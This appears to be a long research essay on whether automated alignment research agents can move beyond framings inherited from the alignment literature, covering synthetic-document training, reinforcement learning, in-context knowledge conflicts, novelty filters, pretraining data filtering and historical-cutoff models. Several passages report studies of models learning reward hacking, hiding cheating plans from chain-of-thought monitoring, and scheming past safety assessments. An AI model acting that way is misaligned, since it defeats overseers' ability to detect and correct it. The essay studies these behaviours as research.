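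These documents would contain factual claims, for instance that changing the rating scheme works better than retraining the model, even though a framing itself isn't true or false in the way a law of gravity is. If the laboratory invents the evidence for those claims, it trains a researcher that is wrong about what works. Using real cases avoids this problem, and Wang and colleagues found that models learned about true events about as well from synthetic documents as from real ones, and sometimes better.

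An AAR that had learned only the vocabulary might propose to "reform the model's internal governance" and then write down the usual DPO loss. To detect this, the laboratory could have another model rewrite every proposal in neutral language. Graders who don't know which AAR wrote each proposal could then say what it changes and what it measures. If the AAR is using the framing, more of its proposals should change the rating scheme or the release process. If the company still selects by user ratings, the AAR should also forecast a higher probability than before that sycophancy will return in the next release after a round of fine-tuning.

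The laboratory also needs problems that institutions didn't cause, such as a bug in the code that formats prompts. Slocum and colleagues found that their models sometimes mentioned an implanted fact where it wasn't relevant, and an AAR that blames institutions for everything has likewise picked up a reflex. A second AAR, trained on documents that use the same vocabulary to describe ordinary fine-tuning, would show how much of any change comes from the vocabulary alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design, implanting contrasting beliefs to test whether a model is seeking reward.

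Training the AAR to pass these tests would be a mistake. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model used facts it hadn't trained on without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9%. But it abandoned the facts under pressure more often than models trained on one fact each. Further training that rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt improved some of its results, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this made their main measure of belief harder to trust, because they had trained the model to do well on it.

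### Reinforcement learning as the other route

With reinforcement learning, a developer only has to reward successful attempts, not describe the new framing. Researchers disagree about whether this can teach a model to do anything its base model couldn't already do.

They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

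pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when k was large. The trained models' solutions were already among those that the base models could produce.

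An invented example shows how both results can be true. A base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 95% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5.5% to 47.5%. With 500 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one. On this view, reinforcement learning can make a framing more likely if the base model already produces it occasionally, but it can't add one the base model lacks. It might even eliminate rare framings by shifting probability to a common one that already scores well.

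Pass@k at large k may overstate the base model's ability, because a model that guesses often enough will sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Another reply, from the ProRL project among others, is that reinforcement learning can go further if it runs for longer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base, in this case using a curriculum that changes the order or difficulty of the problems as the model learns.

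The size of the obstacle depends on how rarely the model succeeds. GRPO, the algorithm Jose and Stastny used, compares a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer fails, the model learns nothing from that group. If an idea appears and works in 1% of attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain a success. At 1 in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 6,250 will. If each attempt took half an hour on one GPU, as in the AAR study, the first success at that lower rate would take nearly six GPU-years on average.

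Longer training could overcome this if partial progress earns a reward. Suppose the institutional approach to sycophancy takes two unusual steps, tracking a chatbot over several releases and then changing how the company rates it, and an AAR has a 1 in 300 chance of taking each. It would take both in one proposal out of 90,000. If the first step alone improves the score, training can make that step common, and the chance of taking both rises to about 1 in 300. If it doesn't, longer training mostly gives the AAR more chances to take both steps in the same proposal.

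Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that using reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved behaviour outside the training domains. But a base model's training data already describes many honest and helpful people, so this is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning can install a framing absent from that data.

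The two routes could work better together. After training on documents about reward hacking, Jose and Stastny's model took less time to learn to cheat, and nearly every run was cheating within 10 to 15 training steps. Documents could likewise make a new framing appear often enough in a model's outputs for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen it. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new reasoning patterns through distillation, which trains it on the outputs of a stronger teacher model.

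Someone still has to supply the framing, either in documents or through a teacher that already uses it. Reinforcement learning removes that requirement only if the developer has a reward that detects when the new framing succeeds, and alignment has few reliable measures of success. For example, the evaluator in the AAR study could not score a proposal to change a company's rating scheme, no matter how well it would work.

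## Whether instructions and documents can override the prior

Changing a model's weights takes thousands of documents or a round of reinforcement learning, whereas adding a paragraph to an AAR's briefing takes almost no work. How much a paragraph can shift the model's framing depends on how strongly its prior favors one framing over another. By Bayes' rule, reading a text multiplies the odds of framing B against framing A by P(text | B) / P(text | A).

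Suppose a model gives odds of 9 to 1 that sycophancy is a habit (A) rather than the effect of a stray cue in the conversation (B). A document would bring the model to even odds if it were nine times as likely under B as under A. If the model's odds were 999 to 1, the same document would leave them at 111 to 1, and reaching even odds would take a document 999 times as likely under B. If each document were three times as likely under B, two would be enough to overcome odds of 9 to 1, but odds of 999 to 1 would take seven. This assumes the documents are independent, and papers that rely on the same experiment are not.

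Real models don't follow this rule closely. A passage about medieval poetry is equally likely no matter who directed *The Dark Knight*, so it shouldn't change a model's answer about who did. Yet *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that in over 60% of such cases, six models disregarded the answer they had learned.

An instruction changes what a model writes while the instruction applies, but it isn't evidence and gives the model no reason to change its prior. A model told to "treat sycophancy as a response to a cue" can comply whether it puts the odds against that explanation at 9 to 1 or 999 to 1, much as a lawyer can argue a case she thinks is weak. An AAR might propose cue-based methods when instructed and still interpret an ambiguous result according to the framing it already favours.

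### When a document contradicts what a model learned

Early experiments on such conflicts gave models mislabeled examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used 16 examples of each class, such as positive and negative sentences, and swapped all the labels. They scored the models' answers on new examples against the true labels, so a model that had learned the swap would score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, about 84% of the way to a perfect reversal, while small models barely changed their answers. Training models to follow instructions made them worse at learning the swap. Google's PaLM models got as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions never did worse than guessing. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models still cannot learn swapped labels.

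Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested factual questions instead. They asked six models 1,294 questions, first from memory and then with a document in which they had changed the answer by a small or large amount. In one case, the correct maximum dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

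Models also followed the document less often when they assigned a higher probability to their own answer. Depending on the subject, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points. Bayes' rule predicts the direction of this effect, but the size of the effect doesn't test the rule, because nobody knows what reliability the models assigned to the documents.

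Those models are now obsolete. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested five newer ones on 450 questions, mostly about the creators and genres of films and books. Each question came with a one-sentence false claim, such as one naming the wrong director.

| Prompt | How often models followed the false claim |
| --- | --- |
| The claim, then the question | 99.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 98.4% (GPT-5.5) |
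| The model's own earlier answer, then the claim as a new source | 85.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 84.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| An instruction to use only the document | Nearly always, for all five models |
| An instruction to use its own knowledge | 6% to 71%, depending on the model |

Once a model had committed to an answer, well-known facts were harder to displace. Llama 4 Maverick followed the claim on 85% of the most obscure items and 54% of the most famous ones.

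The 99% figure probably overstates how easily a document changes what a model believes, because a sentence followed by a question about it looks like a reading test, and some of the facts were so obscure that a model may have had no existing belief to change. The last two rows matter more for an AAR because they show that an instruction can change which source the model uses when the evidence stays the same.

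The quality of the document matters too. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that models followed one about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the two teams made their documents. Longpre's team replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the old name, while Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer. A model's answer can also depend on how authoritative the prompt makes the contradicting claim seem, as in an example about a colour in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026).

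Researchers know less about the mechanism. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, seem to promote what is in the prompt, while others seem to promote what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work in which heads switched between these roles when the conflict between the two sources changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not reliably make a model follow the prompt.

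Disputed facts and facts that change over time may be especially hard to override with a document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact was disputed or changeable predicted resistance to a document better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, an open database, but most of the facts in that test were stable.

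None of these experiments measured how a model frames a research problem. A framing is more like a disputed claim than the name of a film's director, so the near-total compliance on film trivia is a poor guide to how much a document can change a framing. An AAR also seldom sees a claim before it has said anything. It starts each round by reading a file of the methods it has already tried, which resembles the condition in which models first saw their own earlier answer and then resisted more.

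### A filter against unoriginal methods

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of moving AARs away from their usual ideas. In one, they repeated the searches on sycophancy and power seeking with a judge that rejected unoriginal methods. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the web for prior work and rated how surprising each proposal was from 1 to 100. The AARs could train only the proposals that scored above 60. Most solid incremental research falls between 41 and 60, and a score of 61 to 80 means a combination or component that most researchers wouldn't think to try. A rejected proposal used up one of the AAR's rounds, but the AAR could resubmit any number of times.

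With the filter, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. On the benchmarks that the AARs were optimising, the filtered run beat the unfiltered one on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. In the Petri audits, the filtered method for power seeking was far safer than the unfiltered one at every conversation length. The filtered method for sycophancy, despite its better benchmark score, was less safe than the unfiltered one and only slightly safer than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues ran only one filtered search per failure, so the difference between the two failures could be due to chance.

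The design accounts for some of the rise in novelty. The filter admitted only proposals that a Claude model judged surprising, and Claude models also rated the winners. Because resubmissions were unlimited, an AAR could also reword an ordinary method until the judge accepted it.

The judge's scoring criteria limit the result even more. The judge was told to score the core training mechanism, meaning the training signal, the objective and the way the AAR built its data, and to ignore novelty of application. Ordinary fine-tuning based on an entirely new diagnosis could therefore fail, even though a new loss function for curing the sycophancy habit could pass. The experiment shows that AARs can produce less familiar methods when a judge rejects the familiar ones, so they could already generate at least some of these methods but had ranked them low. It doesn't show whether they can produce unfamiliar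 diagnoses.

### Runs that started from human ideas

In the other experiment, thirty new runs were each seeded with one human researcher's idea, and in thirty others the AARs chose their own direction. Both groups worked on the same seven failures and target models. The briefing for a seeded run contained the researcher's whole proposal. It told the AARs to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and to switch to a different mechanism if one clearly worked better after a fair try of the original idea. The seeded runs did about as well as the others.

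The finding that a human's direction added nothing doesn't show whether the alignment literature holds AARs back. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both groups read the same survey of that literature before they proposed anything, so the comparison varied who picked the starting point but not what they had read. The human ideas also came from within the literature, since every participant had published on at least one of the ten failures and the proposals had to cite earlier work. Seeding a run with a human's idea therefore mostly replaces one idea from the field with another.

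Equal scores also don't show whether the seeded AARs developed the human idea into something as good as their own or dropped it and went back to their usual methods. The test with five different human ideas for jailbreaks suggests that going back is common. Teams given the five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams whose members all shared one idea. By the second half of the run, every kind of team was near 0.4 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 1.3 of the eight method families.

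Assigned directions had a more lasting effect in the weak-to-strong experiment, where the directed agents stayed spread across different families of methods and finished with a higher score than the undirected ones. The two studies used different tasks and different Claude models, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Agents may give a detailed proposal a fair try and then drop it for whatever leads the leaderboard, while a vague direction leaves them room to use what they learn without abandoning it. Wen and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that prescribing the agents' workflow often made their results worse, so agents seem to benefit more from a suggested direction than from a prescribed way of working.

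### Ban a framing, supply one, or ask for a new one

A laboratory that wanted its AARs to think differently about sycophancy could put any of these instructions in their briefing:

- Don't treat sycophancy as a habit to train away.
- Treat sycophancy as a response to a stray cue in the conversation.
- Find an explanation of sycophancy that nobody has proposed.

The ban removes one framing and leaves the order of the rest unchanged. If the habit framing has 98% of the probability and the AAR obeys the ban perfectly, every other framing becomes 50 times likelier, and the AAR will most often choose the one that was second most likely. A framing with a 1 in 100,000 chance rises to 1 in 2,000, so there is still about a 93% chance that none of 150 independent attempts would use it.

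The AAR is also unlikely to obey the ban perfectly. Telling a model to act as if it lacked some knowledge doesn't work reliably, as the experiments with simulated cutoff dates showed. The ban also puts the word "habit" into the context, and the AAR may respond by writing about a "disposition" and proposing the same DPO loss. A reviewer can catch this because they know which idea to look for.

An AAR that is given the cue framing doesn't have to find it. It only has to understand the idea and work out what follows, however little weight it gave the idea before. Current models comply with "use only the document", which suggests that they will at least start where they are told. Keeping them there is harder once the first cue-based method scores badly and a familiar method on the leaderboard works. If the briefing lets the AAR switch at that point, as it did in the seeded runs, the AAR may drop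 the supplied framing after only a few proposals. Forbidding the switch prevents this, but the AAR will then keep working on the framing even if it is wrong.

The request for an explanation nobody has proposed is the hardest to carry out, because it gives the AAR no content to work from. Many explanations of sycophancy are unpublished, most of them because they are wrong or pointless, and the AAR has to choose among them using the same prior that the laboratory wanted it to escape. The laboratory is asking for what Stanford calls unconceived alternatives, and Bayes' rule can't help find them, because P(text | B) can't be assigned a value until somebody has stated B.

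It is also the hardest to check. A judge with web search can prove that an idea is old by finding a precedent. If it finds none, the idea may be new, or another field may have published it in different words. The judge must then decide whether the unusual idea is valuable, and if the judge is a language model, its training text probably overlaps heavily with the AAR's. The novelty filter avoided the full difficulty by using a lower standard. It rejected familiar mechanisms without naming them and accepted unusual combinations of known parts.

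### Reading that reinforces the prior

Papers given to an AAR as a check on what its weights contain can instead strengthen the prior if they come from the literature it was trained on. Suppose the model that favours the habit framing by 9 to 1 reads ten papers, nine of which assume a habit and one a cue. If it treats each paper as 2-to-1 evidence for that paper's framing, the odds rise by a factor of 2⁸, or 256, to 2,304 to 1. If those ten papers were also in its training data, it has counted the same evidence twice.

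The librarian agents' weights influence what they look for, which can bias the selection before the AAR reads anything. The survey's format also favoured training methods, because Chen and colleagues required each entry to describe a method, including its objective or loss and a recipe with hyperparameters. A fine-tuning paper fits that template easily, but an argument that the user is sometimes right does not, because it has no loss function. One librarian did cover causes and the pitfalls of the usual metrics, so such an argument could have been included there.

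Even then, the AAR might give it little weight. According to research that Jeripity Venkata reviews, models given conflicting passages tend to prefer the one that agrees with what they already know.

Reading is still useful. The survey can include work published after the model's training data ends, and the AAR that borrowed from continual learning found its methods in papers from 2025 and 2026. A large amount of consistent reading can also override what a model has memorised. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment in which models given 50 to 100 passages gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. A long survey drawn from other fields might therefore shift an AAR's framing even if one dissenting paper would not, though that experiment also dealt with facts.

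The existing run without a literature review can't settle this, because the published comparison covers only scores. A better test would give AARs with the same weights either the usual survey, an equally long one from searches that avoid alignment vocabulary, or no survey. Internet access would have to be off for all three groups, since an AAR that can search the web can rebuild the usual survey. Graders who don't know which survey an AAR read could then sort its proposals by the cause it gives for sycophancy. If the group with the usual survey gave fewer different causes than the group with none, reading the survey would be narrowing the explanations AARs consider.

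## What happens if the alignment literature is left out of training

To see what an AAR would propose if it had not been trained on alignment papers, a developer would have to remove them from the data before pretraining. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested doing this in 2023, though to improve safety rather than originality. He reasoned that a misaligned model would have more trouble evading human tests and oversight if its training data contained little about them. The simplest version of his plan excludes LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar sites, along with arXiv's machine-learning papers. He guessed that this would remove about 80% of the relevant text, and he expected developers to filter more selectively in practice.

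Millidge argued that a model pretrained without the alignment literature can still help with alignment research, because developers can train it on that literature later. They would first use whatever tools they have to check that the model is safe, and only then fine-tune a specialised copy on alignment research under close monitoring. He would keep some material, such as a laboratory's exact tests, even from that copy.

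He also considered whether leaving this material out would make a model less capable in general. Training on code seems to improve a model's reasoning, and machine-learning papers might do the same. He doubted that the forums do, since they make up such a small part of a training set. But a model that knows little about AI would also give policymakers and the public worse advice about it, and maths and coding benchmarks wouldn't detect this.

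### Ways to keep text out

Blocking whole websites is easy but imprecise. It leaves mirrors and quotations in the data while removing thousands of LessWrong posts that have nothing to do with AI. The alignment text that remains can still be a large share of the data on a topic. In the earlier invented example, the alignment corpus supplied 9 million of the 12 million tokens about sycophancy. If a filter removes 80% of those 9 million, the corpus still supplies 1.8 million of the remaining 4.8 million, or 37.5%.

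Authors can mark their pages with a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, so that developers can search for it and drop every page that contains it. This works only if authors add the string, copies of the page keep it and developers look for it. Site owners can also limit how fast anyone downloads pages or ask crawlers to stay away, but a commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* concedes that none of these measures is foolproof. The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* suggests sharing new threat models only with people well placed to act on them, though it acknowledges that outside researchers would then know less about the risks that leading groups take most seriously.

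A topic classifier labels each document by its content, so it can catch an alignment essay on any site. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead filters individual tokens, which could let a developer keep a general machine-learning paper and filter out only its paragraph on deceptive models. The same paper reports that filtering can still work with unreliable labels if the pretraining run is large enough.

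### What filtering a topic achieves

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of topic filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make open-weight models ignorant of biology related to weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In one version, a small classifier checked the flagged midtraining documents and restored those it labeled harmless. Keywords alone removed 9.36% of the midtraining documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

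O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about the missing biology when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their overall scores on benchmarks covering other subjects did not drop, though the researchers warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

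A similar experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful information about weapons from the pretraining data. Removing it cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third. For example, a model that would have scored 55% on a test where guessing scores 25% would score 45%.

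One experiment has removed part of the alignment literature. In October 2026, Kyle O'Brien and three colleagues published a research note on models pretrained without text about how an AI might undermine human oversight. These models knew much less about that subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This suggests that Millidge's plan is feasible for at least one part of the field, and that developers could carry it out without discarding all text about machine learning. The experiment did not test what research the models would propose.

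Filtering the training data may remove a fact more easily than a framing. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with studies in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, found in only a few documents, and fails on general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The name of a benchmark is precise knowledge, but the idea that bad behaviour is a habit to train away is more general. It also appears in parenting manuals and dog-training guides, and general machine-learning papers treat most faults in a model as something more training can fix. An AAR trained without any alignment papers could therefore still learn that framing.

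### Teaching the literature back

*Deep Ignorance* also tested something close to the second half of Millidge's plan, in which developers train a specialised copy on the material left out of the original's training. To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, in two passes over the same texts. After 10,000 training steps, the models still lacked much of this knowledge.

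That is useful in a safeguard but a problem for anyone who wants the model to become an expert. The fine-tuning used about as many tokens as the whole alignment corpus contains, by a rough 2026 estimate, so an AAR trained on the literature only in a short final stage might have gaps in its knowledge. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a single claim, and few ideas in alignment have that many documents written about them. A laboratory could get around this by training for longer or by generating many paraphrases of each paper.

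A model trained on the alignment literature late may learn the field's attitudes faster than its details. In the alignment pretraining experiments, documents added near the end of training changed base models' behaviour more than documents spread throughout. If late training has the same effect on how a model frames problems, the specialised copy could quickly learn the field's usual way of setting up a problem without yet knowing the objections to it. No experiment has tested this.

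Supplying the text in context is much quicker. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could see the abstract. A filtered AAR could therefore use facts from an alignment paper in its context. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the result is weak evidence of whether such a model could judge which of 50 papers matters. An experiment on originality also has to withhold the survey as well as filter the training data, because the model could get the removed literature from the survey.

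### Fresh ideas or old mistakes

If the literature narrows what an AAR considers, a model that never read it should explain failures in more varied ways. If asked why a chatbot gives in to its users, the model might compare the chatbot to a salesman on commission or a witness under cross-examination. The first comparison suggests changing what the chatbot gains by agreeing, and the second suggests changing how people question it.

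The literature also records past mistakes. A model trained without it might train a chatbot against the same audit it later uses to check the chatbot, which would raise the score but make the audit uninformative. It might also reward answers that users approve of and inadvertently train the chatbot to flatter them. Alignment researchers have written about both mistakes at length, and without their work a newcomer could easily spend weeks rediscovering them.

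Graders could test these predictions by tracing each of the model's proposals to its earliest published precedent and looking up the objections to it. If the model is approaching the field afresh, more of its proposals should have no precedent, and some of those should work on benchmarks that it didn't optimise for. If it is repeating history, its proposals should resemble the field's early ideas and have flaws that later papers describe.

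Leaving out the alignment literature might change little, because a model could arrive at techniques such as self-training from general machine-learning papers alone. The briefing could also reveal the standard diagnosis, so the experimenters would have to describe the chatbot's behaviour in plain words and leave the choice of measure to the model.

Leaving out the literature might be worthwhile even if it leads to more mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of an ordinary AAR's proposals use an unfamiliar framing and 60% of those are technically sound. Out of 150 proposals, an average of 0.9 will be both unfamiliar and sound. If leaving out the literature raises the 1% to 10% and lowers the 60% to 20%, the average rises to 3. With ten times as many unfamiliar proposals, there is a gain as long as the share that are sound falls by less than a factor of ten and somebody can tell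 the sound proposals from the rest. A laboratory could use an AAR trained on the literature for this, since its training would have covered the old objections, but it might also reject the new ideas for being unfamiliar.

### Models that stop at a date

Nobody seems to have compared the research proposals of AARs trained with and without the alignment literature. The closest evidence on originality comes from "vintage" models such as talkie, which developers train only on text written before a chosen date. Experimenters can then look in the models' answers for ideas that first appeared after that date.

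Talkie is one of several models with a historical cutoff. Researchers at the University of Zurich made another group, the Ranke-4B family. According to a summary on the programming news site daily.dev, the training data for these models ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946, and the developers intend them for studying how people in those periods wrote and thought. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists the Ranke models at 4 billion parameters and 80 billion training tokens. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes similar work in classical Chinese, excludes MonadGPT from this group because it is a fine-tuned modern model and so has no real cutoff.

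In the best demonstration of a vintage model doing something new for its period, talkie's developers showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python functions and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. The models solved some of the problems, although Python and digital computers did not exist when their training text was written. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

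*Introducing talkie* reports that the only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example, and that the vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. The idea of programming came from the examples, and talkie contributed an understanding that decoding reverses encoding. An AAR that had never read an alignment paper could probably imitate a few sample experiments in the same way, but the samples would also expose it to their framing.

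Talkie's developers name the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation as possible targets for larger discoveries, but nobody seems to have shown convincingly that a vintage model can reach a theory or invention of that kind unaided. The developers measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This confirms that the cutoff mostly worked, but it doesn't test whether the model can invent anything.

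Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proof, but have no mechanism for producing a new explanatory hypothesis. His main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with very little observational data to guide him. If Zahavy is right, a model trained without the alignment literature would lack the existing hypotheses and be unable to produce new ones. But his is a position paper, and its main example is unusually hard. An AAR can run a small experiment in half an hour, so it has far more data to work from than Einstein did.

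### Small models and leaked text

A vintage model's failure to invent something is weak evidence about larger models, because today's vintage models struggle with much easier tasks. *A Language Model from 1913* introduces TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The paper compares it with other models on difficult multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing would score about 25%.

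| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

A model that can't beat guessing on school science could not have derived relativity. Talkie does worse than its modern twin partly because some test questions are about things that nobody knew at the time. When talkie's developers removed such questions from their own tests, the difference roughly halved. Poor machine transcription accounts for some of the rest. In the developers' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. In April 2026 the developers estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for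 a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but still far weaker than the models behind current AARs.

Leakage creates the opposite problem, because a model might succeed only because later text slipped into its training data. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Later text can get in when library catalogues misdate books or modern editors add introductions to old ones. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard GPT-1900 base model includes some post-1900 data, which is why its developer also trained a stricter version.

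Post-training can also introduce modern ideas and style into a model trained on old text. Talkie's developers used Claude as the judge during reinforcement learning, and an earlier version of the model ended up answering in listicles. TypewriterLM's developers tried to prevent this by building every training answer from words in a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words. Even so, Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked. The stricter GPT-1900 pipeline ends with reinforcement learning for discovery. If the reward favours answers that resemble the theory physicists later adopted, the training supplies part of that theory. An AAR trained without alignment papers would face the same risk if the model judging its answers had been trained on them.

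A more recent cutoff would suit alignment better than 1913 or 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve models whose training text ends in successive years from 2011 to 2022. A model with a 2016 cutoff would have been trained on text about computers and neural networks but on little alignment writing, since the field was still tiny. Experimenters could ask it how to teach a machine a goal that nobody can write down, and see whether its answer included learning from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. The TiMaGPT models are much too weak for this, because they are the size of the smallest GPT-2 and can only continue text. A 2016 cutoff would also remove every later advance in machine learning, which a topic filter would keep.

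Modular training might allow a cleaner comparison. AE Studio (2026), a company that worked with Anthropic on the method, describes training a model to store knowledge of a dangerous topic in a separate module that developers can remove. It reports that one such model matched several models trained separately from scratch, at every size tested. If the module held what the model learned from alignment writing, a laboratory could compare an AAR's proposals with and without the module, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The reported result comes from a press release about topics such as virology, which have clearer boundaries than a way of framing research. Removing the module would not remove any framing that the model had also learned from general machine-learning papers.

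## When experiments correct an inherited assumption

If an AAR starts with a wrong explanation of sycophancy and its next experiment exposes the mistake, it loses only half an hour of GPU time. An assumption inherited from the literature does lasting harm only when experimental results fail to correct it.

A result can correct a framing only if a rival framing predicts a different result. Suppose an AAR puts the odds at 9 to 1 that sycophancy is a habit rather than a response to a stray cue in the conversation. Fine-tuning the model to keep its answer when a user disagrees should raise its score under either explanation, so a higher score leaves the odds at 9 to 1. If the AAR instead rewords the user's message to remove the suspected cue but keep the disagreement, the model might stop changing its answer. If that result is ten times as likely under the cue explanation, the odds fall to 9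 to 10. The AARs that switched methods partway through a run could do so because the leaderboard compared methods directly, but it did not compare explanations for the model's behavior.

### Empirical and conceptual research

How easily researchers can run such a test depends on the kind of question. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides alignment research into empirical work, which experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof can check, and conceptual work, which people judge mainly by thinking and arguing about it. Work that can be checked by experiment or formal methods counts as empirical, however original it is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

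An experiment can check the assumption that a model has stopped cheating once it stops expressing an intention to cheat. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes includes a plan to cheat. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising such plans in training hid the bad intentions but did not remove the reward hacking. An AAR could discover this too if it measured the cheating separately from the stated plans, but it would wrongly report success if it scored only the plans.

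Several proposals for supervising very capable AI assume that people can judge a claim that is too hard for them if AI breaks it into parts they can judge. In 2018, for example, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Carlsmith lists the proposal as conceptual research, although such ideas have since become easier to test. Researchers can have one model argue for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, then count how often an uninformed judge picks correctly. But debate is meant for research that no human can evaluate, where nobody has an answer key. People still have to judge whether success on the easier questions carries over to that research.

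Several disputed assumptions in the alignment literature are also conceptual, including the idea that a capable AI will maximise a utility function. If a current model makes inconsistent choices, a defender of that idea can reply that the model isn't capable enough yet.

A single project can contain both kinds of question. An AAR can quickly measure how often a model changes its answer, but it can't determine by measurement whether the change was a fault. In a comment on the division, Carlsmith agreed that how easily people can verify something is "what ultimately matters".

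He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part, because experimenters can inspect and alter a model's internals and run tests at computer speed. Progress is easiest to check when the goal is to raise a number, as it was for the AARs. Anthropic reports that the AARs closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But according to Chen and colleagues, the humans had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a score. The AARs could try again after each result, and this feedback probably explains as much of the difference as the quality of the initial ideas does.

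Carlsmith also hopes that automated empirical research will produce better ways to check conceptual work. For example, experimenters could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether help from an AI makes those people better judges.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent tries to deceive them.

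Bowkis and colleagues describe a program in which each generation of agents does the research needed to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, developers deploy that generation, and it starts work on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents aren't scheming, and they set sabotage aside.

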